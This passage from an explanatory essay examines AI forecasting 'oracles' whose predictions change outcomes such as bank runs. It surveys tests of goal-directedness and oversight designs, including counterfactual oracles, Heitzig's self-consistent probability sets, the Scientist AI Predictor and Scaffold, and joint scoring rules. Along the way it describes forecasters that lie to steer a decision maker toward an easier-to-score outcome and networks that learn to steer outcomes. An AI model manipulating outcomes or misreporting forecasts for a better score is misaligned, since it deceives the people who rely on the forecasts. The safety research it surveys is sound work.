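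The same remedy didn't work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where recommendations changed both readers' interests and who kept using the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed its users faster. It changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its influence.

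These results support the earlier warning about a developer who trains many oracles and keeps the one with the best score. They don't show that the methods that passed are safe for a bank-run oracle. In both small tests, the learner influenced only later rounds, whereas a bank-run forecast affects the outcome that determines its own score. A policy-gradient method that ignores all future rewards could therefore pass the dilemma test and still learn to exaggerate.

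### Newer measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure compares a goal's predictions with random choice, criticise the causal definition for depending on how one draws the model. The experimenter must mark some variables, such as the iciness of the floor, as mechanisms, and without those markings the same mouse no longer counts as an agent. They also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no verdict, and say the causal method is too theoretical to apply in practice.

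But MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a weakness that the causal definition was designed to avoid. It tests how well a goal predicts behaviour in familiar situations, so a false goal that coincides with the true one in those situations can score just as well. They suggest that applying the measure across deliberately changed situations might distinguish the two goals, but leave this for future work.

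On their measure, a system always scores zero for a goal that it can't affect. An oracle that forecasts only eclipses would score zero for a preference about eclipses, even if it would act on that preference given the chance. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that such a zero means only that every behaviour fits the goal equally well. A developer who tests an oracle on events it can't influence may therefore learn nothing about what it will do once people start reading its forecasts.

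The other result concerns goals that are only means to an end. Suppose an oracle wants the newspaper to sell more copies, and its forecasts can affect sales only by making a run more or less likely. Then it must score at least as high for a goal about runs as for a goal about sales. The measure can't show which of the two the oracle wants for its own sake unless someone gives its forecasts another way to affect sales.

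Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate a further difficulty with the example of two mice that watch each other while looking for cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other chooses, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. A reaction curve avoids this by summarising how all the readers respond. It would stop working as a summary if readers began to ask why the oracle had printed a number, and the oracle began to anticipate their suspicions.

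Another recent measure is whether a system uses the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on tasks that involved gathering information about blocks and arranging them, then compared each model's results with what its known abilities should have allowed. Most models fell short, but the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to full goal-directedness. Encouraging the models in the prompt made only some difference.

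A similar comparison would help with an oracle that doesn't seem to prefer calm. The tester could first ask it to predict how readers would react to different forecasts. If it can't, its failure to choose the calming forecast is weak evidence about what it wants. If it predicts their reactions well and still prints 0.8, a preference for calm becomes much less plausible.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a system that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned what causes what in its environment. An oracle that responded correctly to many changes in readers' behaviour would seem to need such knowledge too. However, the proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to ordinary forecasting but not to a forecast that can start a bank run.

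### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have run either the agent-versus-device test or the causal test on a real oracle whose forecasts affect outcomes. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) comes close. Park had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro forecast markets during two past booms and busts, including the dot-com bubble, and told them more in each of four steps about the theory that forecasters influence the markets they study. This changes what a model believes about its influence, but the forecasts had no actual influence because the prices were historical.

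*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training language models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. After one round, a model's predictions could therefore describe how it used to behave, which the paper calls a fixed-point problem. Repeating the training would be a form of correction, with the model's own behaviour in the place of the depositors'. But the experiment wasn't designed to test how a model chooses among several self-descriptions that would each come true.

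A comment on the post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* describes a plan to test whether training could stop a predictor from exploiting its influence. The commenter shared Treutlein and Hudson's doubt about training only on outcomes that forecasts can't affect.

Even a well-run experiment would need assumptions to infer goals from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that experimenters who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal, but only if the agent pursues the goal perfectly and generalises perfectly to each new environment. The paper considers this unlikely for agents built from language models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still includes precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" for measuring AI systems in its list of things mathematicians could contribute.

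Researchers could run a small version of the missing experiment without real banks by simulating depositors who follow a chosen reaction curve. They could train one group of oracles by policy gradients and another with outcomes held fixed, so they would know roughly how each oracle came to choose its forecasts. A second team, who knew only the forecasts, could change the depositors' reactions, the scoring rule and the baseline, and try to work out which group each oracle came from.

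## If the selection rule is fixed in advance, is there any preference left to attribute?

If someone has written down an oracle's selection rule, an observer doesn't have to infer it from the oracle's forecasts. Several designs fix the rule in advance, so the mechanical description is true by construction.

### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

The oldest of these designs is Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. At random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. The oracle can earn a score only on these occasions, called erasures, so what happens after people read an answer can't affect its score. Its best report is therefore the baseline, a single number, so the oracle has nothing to choose between.

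Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because in their toy model publishing a correct baseline raises the profit by 30%. On the bank-run curve with a baseline of 0.2, such an oracle would publish 0.2, and the real chance of a run would be 0.158.

Heitzig objects to this answer because someone who asks an oracle a question knows that they will read the reply, so the condition "assuming I never learn the answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in.

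For warnings, this can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In the earlier example, the government rescues a bank only if the forecast is gloomy enough. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.8, the bank's probability of failure without a rescue. The government would then step in, and the bank would probably survive.

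The design still requires care when an answer is erased. If the newspaper then asks a second oracle the same question, the first oracle has to predict how readers will react to the second one's answer. The automatic process also needs an outcome to check, so an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries it even when the answer stays hidden.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

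Heitzig wants an answer that is still true after people have read it, and accepts that it will influence them. He worries about the oracle's discretion, because if several forecasts would each come true, a capable system could learn to exploit whatever picks one of them. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

It is too weak to require only that the real probability lie in the oracle's set once the set has been announced. In the start-up example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 each come true once announced, so the set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9. The two sets are the same size, so the oracle would still have to choose between them even if it preferred smaller sets. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets the requirement, but it gives the founder no information.

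Heitzig's stricter requirement allows for readers who act on only part of the answer. Let f(C) be the real probability of the event after the oracle reports the set C. If it reports nothing, the probability is f(∅), the baseline. A set is self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set contains exactly the probabilities that can result when a reader acts as though some part of it, C′, were the whole answer. C′ can be empty, so the set always includes the baseline.

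The rescued bank is an example. Its baseline is 0.8, so 0.8 must be in the set. A government that reads 0.8 rescues the bank, which lowers the probability to 0.1, so 0.1 must be in the set too. A government that reads only 0.1 does nothing, which leads back to 0.8. If the government goes by the higher number when it sees both, the full answer leads to 0.1. No new numbers appear, so the oracle's self-consistent answer is 0.1 and 0.8 together, even though no single forecast would be accurate.

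There is always a smallest self-consistent set. Call a set sealed if no reading of it leads outside it. The range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one such set exists. Let M be the set of numbers that belong to every sealed set. Any reading of M is also a reading of every sealed set, so it leads to a number in all of them, and therefore in M. This makes M sealed too. If M contained a number that no reading produced, we could remove it and get a smaller sealed set, but every sealed set contains M. So M is self-consistent, and no self-consistent set is smaller. This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Heitzig uses. Unlike the proof that an accurate single forecast exists, this argument doesn't require the world to react continuously.

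The oracle can build this set by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the probability that results from each possible reading of the set so far. If the process never ends, the practical version of the answer also includes the numbers it approaches. When the forecast has no influence, every reading leads to the same probability, so the answer is a single ordinary forecast.

### What the founder would hear

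In Heitzig's start-up example, the baseline is 0.4. If the oracle announces a single number p, the real chance of success is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

Ambiguity unsettles the founder. If she hears a set whose lowest and highest numbers are a distance w apart, with midpoint m, the chance moves towards the baseline:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The set starts with 0.40. Announcing 0.40 alone leads to 0.31, so 0.31 joins it. Of the two new readings this creates, 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and 0.31 with 0.40 leads to 0.27. Heitzig continued this process by computer. The final answer contains roughly every number from 0.10 to 0.26 and a few scattered points above, such as 0.31 and 0.40. Nothing lies between those two points because only silence leads to 0.40, and every other permitted reading leads to 0.31 or less.

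The answer includes 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although those forecasts would also come true. Repeated correction moves away from 0.8, as it does from 0.6 on the bank-run curve, so from the baseline of 0.4, which lies below 0.8, it never reaches the optimistic forecasts. Heitzig therefore offers an alternative rule, which reports the smallest self-consistent set that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. The rule's "even-handed" answer is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

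A set with holes in it is awkward to report, so the oracle could restrict itself to unbroken ranges. The smallest self-consistent range then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. Heitzig proves this on three conditions:

- The real probability changes continuously with a single announced number.
- It never falls when that number rises.
- Announcing a range never leads to a probability outside those that the individual numbers in the range would produce.

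The start-up example breaks the last condition for some very high ranges, such as 0.95 to 1. This doesn't matter here because the answer is the range from 0.10 to 0.40, and no reading of that range leads outside it.

On the bank-run curve, the self-consistent range for a baseline of 0.55 is 0.1 to 0.55. Stopping at the nearest stable fixed point may seem more natural, and since 0.55 is nearer to 0.9 than to 0.1, the oracle would then report 0.55 to 0.9. But a reader who took 0.55 at face value would make the real chance about 0.54, which is outside that range.

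### Separating the predictor from the part that publishes

Scientist AI is a research programme at LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. Its design has a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, the code that selects what to release. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to answer questions such as "how likely is a run if the released forecast is 0.3?" *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach, in which training includes questions about many possible outputs. The answers trace out the reaction curve without requiring the Predictor to pick a point on it. Heitzig's objection to the counterfactual oracle doesn't apply to these questions, since each assumes that people read the forecast. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to them is still an open problem.

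The Scaffold then looks for a forecast that would be accurate once released. If there is none, it can release the one with the smallest error. If there are several, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, and Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. Under that rule, the Scaffold will release 0.1 if the designers count a bank run as harm. A guardrail also withholds any forecast that would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer. If the probability of a run with no answer is 0.2, releasing 0.9 would multiply the odds of a run by 36.

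The programme's first plan, set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, was more cautious about the influence of the system's answers. It aimed to avoid self-fulfilling predictions and suggested withholding answers that would, for example, influence an election.

Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold could break ties by choosing the smallest self-consistent set. A network would predict what happens after each hypothetical report, and a separate search would use those predictions to find the set. The network would be scored only on accuracy, provided that a stop-gradient or something similar kept the search result out of its training. Fornasiere and colleagues hint at a related rule in a footnote, which is to choose the answer that "commits the least about the future". But the Scaffold releases a single output, so it would need redesigning to release sets.

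### Giving the choice to the editor

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) leaves the choice to the person who asks. In the newspaper example, the editor would privately ask how likely a bank run is after each possible headline, then print the headline they prefer. The private forecast would affect the depositors only through the editor's choice of headline.

A single forecaster could still lie to influence the editor's decision. Hudson uses an example from an earlier paper by Othman and Sandholm, in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker chooses the better action, and the forecaster scores −0.69 on average under the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses the worse one. The forecaster's average score then rises to −0.56, because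 the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. If both tell this lie, both get zero. If one instead reports the true 50%, and the person goes by the more favourable forecast, the person takes the better action. Before subtraction, the honest forecaster then averages −0.69 and the liar −0.92, so the honest forecaster's final score averages 0.22. Making the outcome easier to predict no longer improves a forecaster's final score, because it helps both forecasters equally.

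The proof covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. In any equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its own report, the person takes the action they most prefer and every forecaster reports the true probabilities for that action. Forecasts about the other actions may be wrong because they are never scored. In toy experiments, training on this score also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

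With this design, someone who wants to predict tomorrow's headline should study the editor's preferences.

### Is there anything left for the oracle to want?

The designs would release different answers for the bank-run curve. The table assumes that depositors react to a range as Heitzig's theorem requires.

| Design | Baseline 0.2 | Baseline 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as if nobody will read it | 0.2 | 0.7 |
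| Smallest self-consistent range | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Even-handed range | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Accurate forecast with the least predicted harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Heitzig argues that an oracle that reports the smallest set has no agency in its choice of answer, because the rule leaves it nothing to select. We can still describe it by a goal, as we can any system. Heitzig calls the smallest set the least-committal answer, so we might say the oracle wants to commit itself as little as possible. But a smaller set rules out more than a larger one, so we could equally say it wants to be as precise as possible. These desires sound like opposites, yet they pick out the same set. By Dennett's test, neither adds anything, because predicting the oracle from either one requires the calculation that the rule already describes.

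The rule also favours neither high nor low numbers. If asked about the start-up's chance of failure instead of success, the oracle would report 0.60 to 0.90 instead of 0.10 to 0.40. Rewording the question exposed the bias of an oracle that always printed the lowest accurate number, but it would reveal no such bias here. An observer who saw only banks with low baselines might therefore conclude that this oracle prefers calm, but seeing its answer for a bank with a baseline of 0.7 would correct that impression.

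However, the preference may now belong to the designer. By Heitzig's formula, a founder who hears the even-handed range ends up with a 41% chance of success. If she hears the smallest set, whose lowest and highest numbers are 0.10 and 0.40, her chance is about 22%. The designer's choice of rule can therefore nearly double her chance. Heitzig acknowledges that this is a real decision, but says that either rule would leave the oracle without a choice. A defender can add that the designer makes the decision once, in public, without knowing which start-ups will come up. The designer would then find it hard to favour anyone in particular, but could still favour optimism in general.

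The designer also has to decide what counts as no answer. If a newspaper prints nothing about a bank, depositors may stay calm, but if it reports that the oracle declined to comment, they may start a run. These two baselines can lead to different sets.

Readers also have some discretion over how to use the oracle's answer. If the oracle puts a start-up's chance of success at "0.10 to 0.90" and a journalist prints only "90%", the article will report a 90% chance of success even though the oracle's answer was correct.

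Bengio and colleagues allow some preferences, but they want any agency in the system to be in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it. If the Scaffold picks the accurate forecast with the least predicted harm, "it prefers calm banks" is true of the whole system, and we can use that description to predict its answer however the newspaper words the question. The best argument for choosing forecasts this way is the harm a neutral rule can cause. With a baseline of 0.7, the smallest range is 0.7 to 0.9, and under the theorem's conditions the real chance of a run will be at least 0.7. Printing 0.1 would have been just as accurate and would have prevented most of the runs.

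Heitzig's side can reasonably reply that somebody must then define harm, whereas a rule that doesn't refer to outcomes needs no such definition. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that a definition able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole alignment problem.

### When the network departs from the rule

All of this assumes that the system follows its rule. The search may be exact, but it relies on a trained network's estimates. On the bank-run curve, a baseline of 0.59 gives the range 0.1 to 0.59, and a baseline of 0.61 gives 0.61 to 0.9. A network could therefore switch the answer from mostly calm to mostly panic by shifting its estimate of the baseline by two percentage points. Ordinary results would not reveal the error, because once the newspaper has printed an answer, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had printed nothing. Heitzig lists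 as an open question how to estimate reactions to reports the oracle never makes.

Hudson describes several ways a network could come to steer outcomes even if training never deliberately rewards steering. For example, it might learn to search internally for the forecast with the highest expected score.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network is very unlikely to arise if nothing in training favours it. They argue that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error occurred in 1% of possible networks, independently of the others, only one network in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

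This argument is weaker for a single bank near its tipping point, where one small error is enough to change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated mistakes like this from their guarantee. But one error doesn't show a preference, because a network that consistently favoured calm would have to skew its estimates in the right direction for bank after bank. Bengio and colleagues expect that kind of coordination to be rare.

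Bengio and colleagues also propose a formal standard for having no such preference, which requires a predictor's answers to stay the same when one swaps future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand. This follows Fornasiere and colleagues, who define a goal-directed system as one that treats two outcomes differently when everything else about them is equal. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and forecasts influence the direction. A predictor that steers the number towards +5 from both sides fails, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. A predictor that steers it towards zero can pass, because zero is its own mirror image. Similarly, a check that swapped only "run" and "no run" would miss a preference for predictable outcomes, because that preference stays the same under the swap.

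People can also add goals from outside. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve some aim and telling it what happened. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore places the Predictor inside a wider system with independent verification and operational controls.

Borrowing from the counterfactual design, a newspaper could run one such check on its oracle by withholding the forecast for a few randomly chosen banks and comparing the oracle's baseline estimates with what happened. If the estimates were too low mainly for banks just above a tipping point, the written rule would no longer be enough to predict the oracle's answers, and the claim "it prefers calm banks" would be worth testing again.
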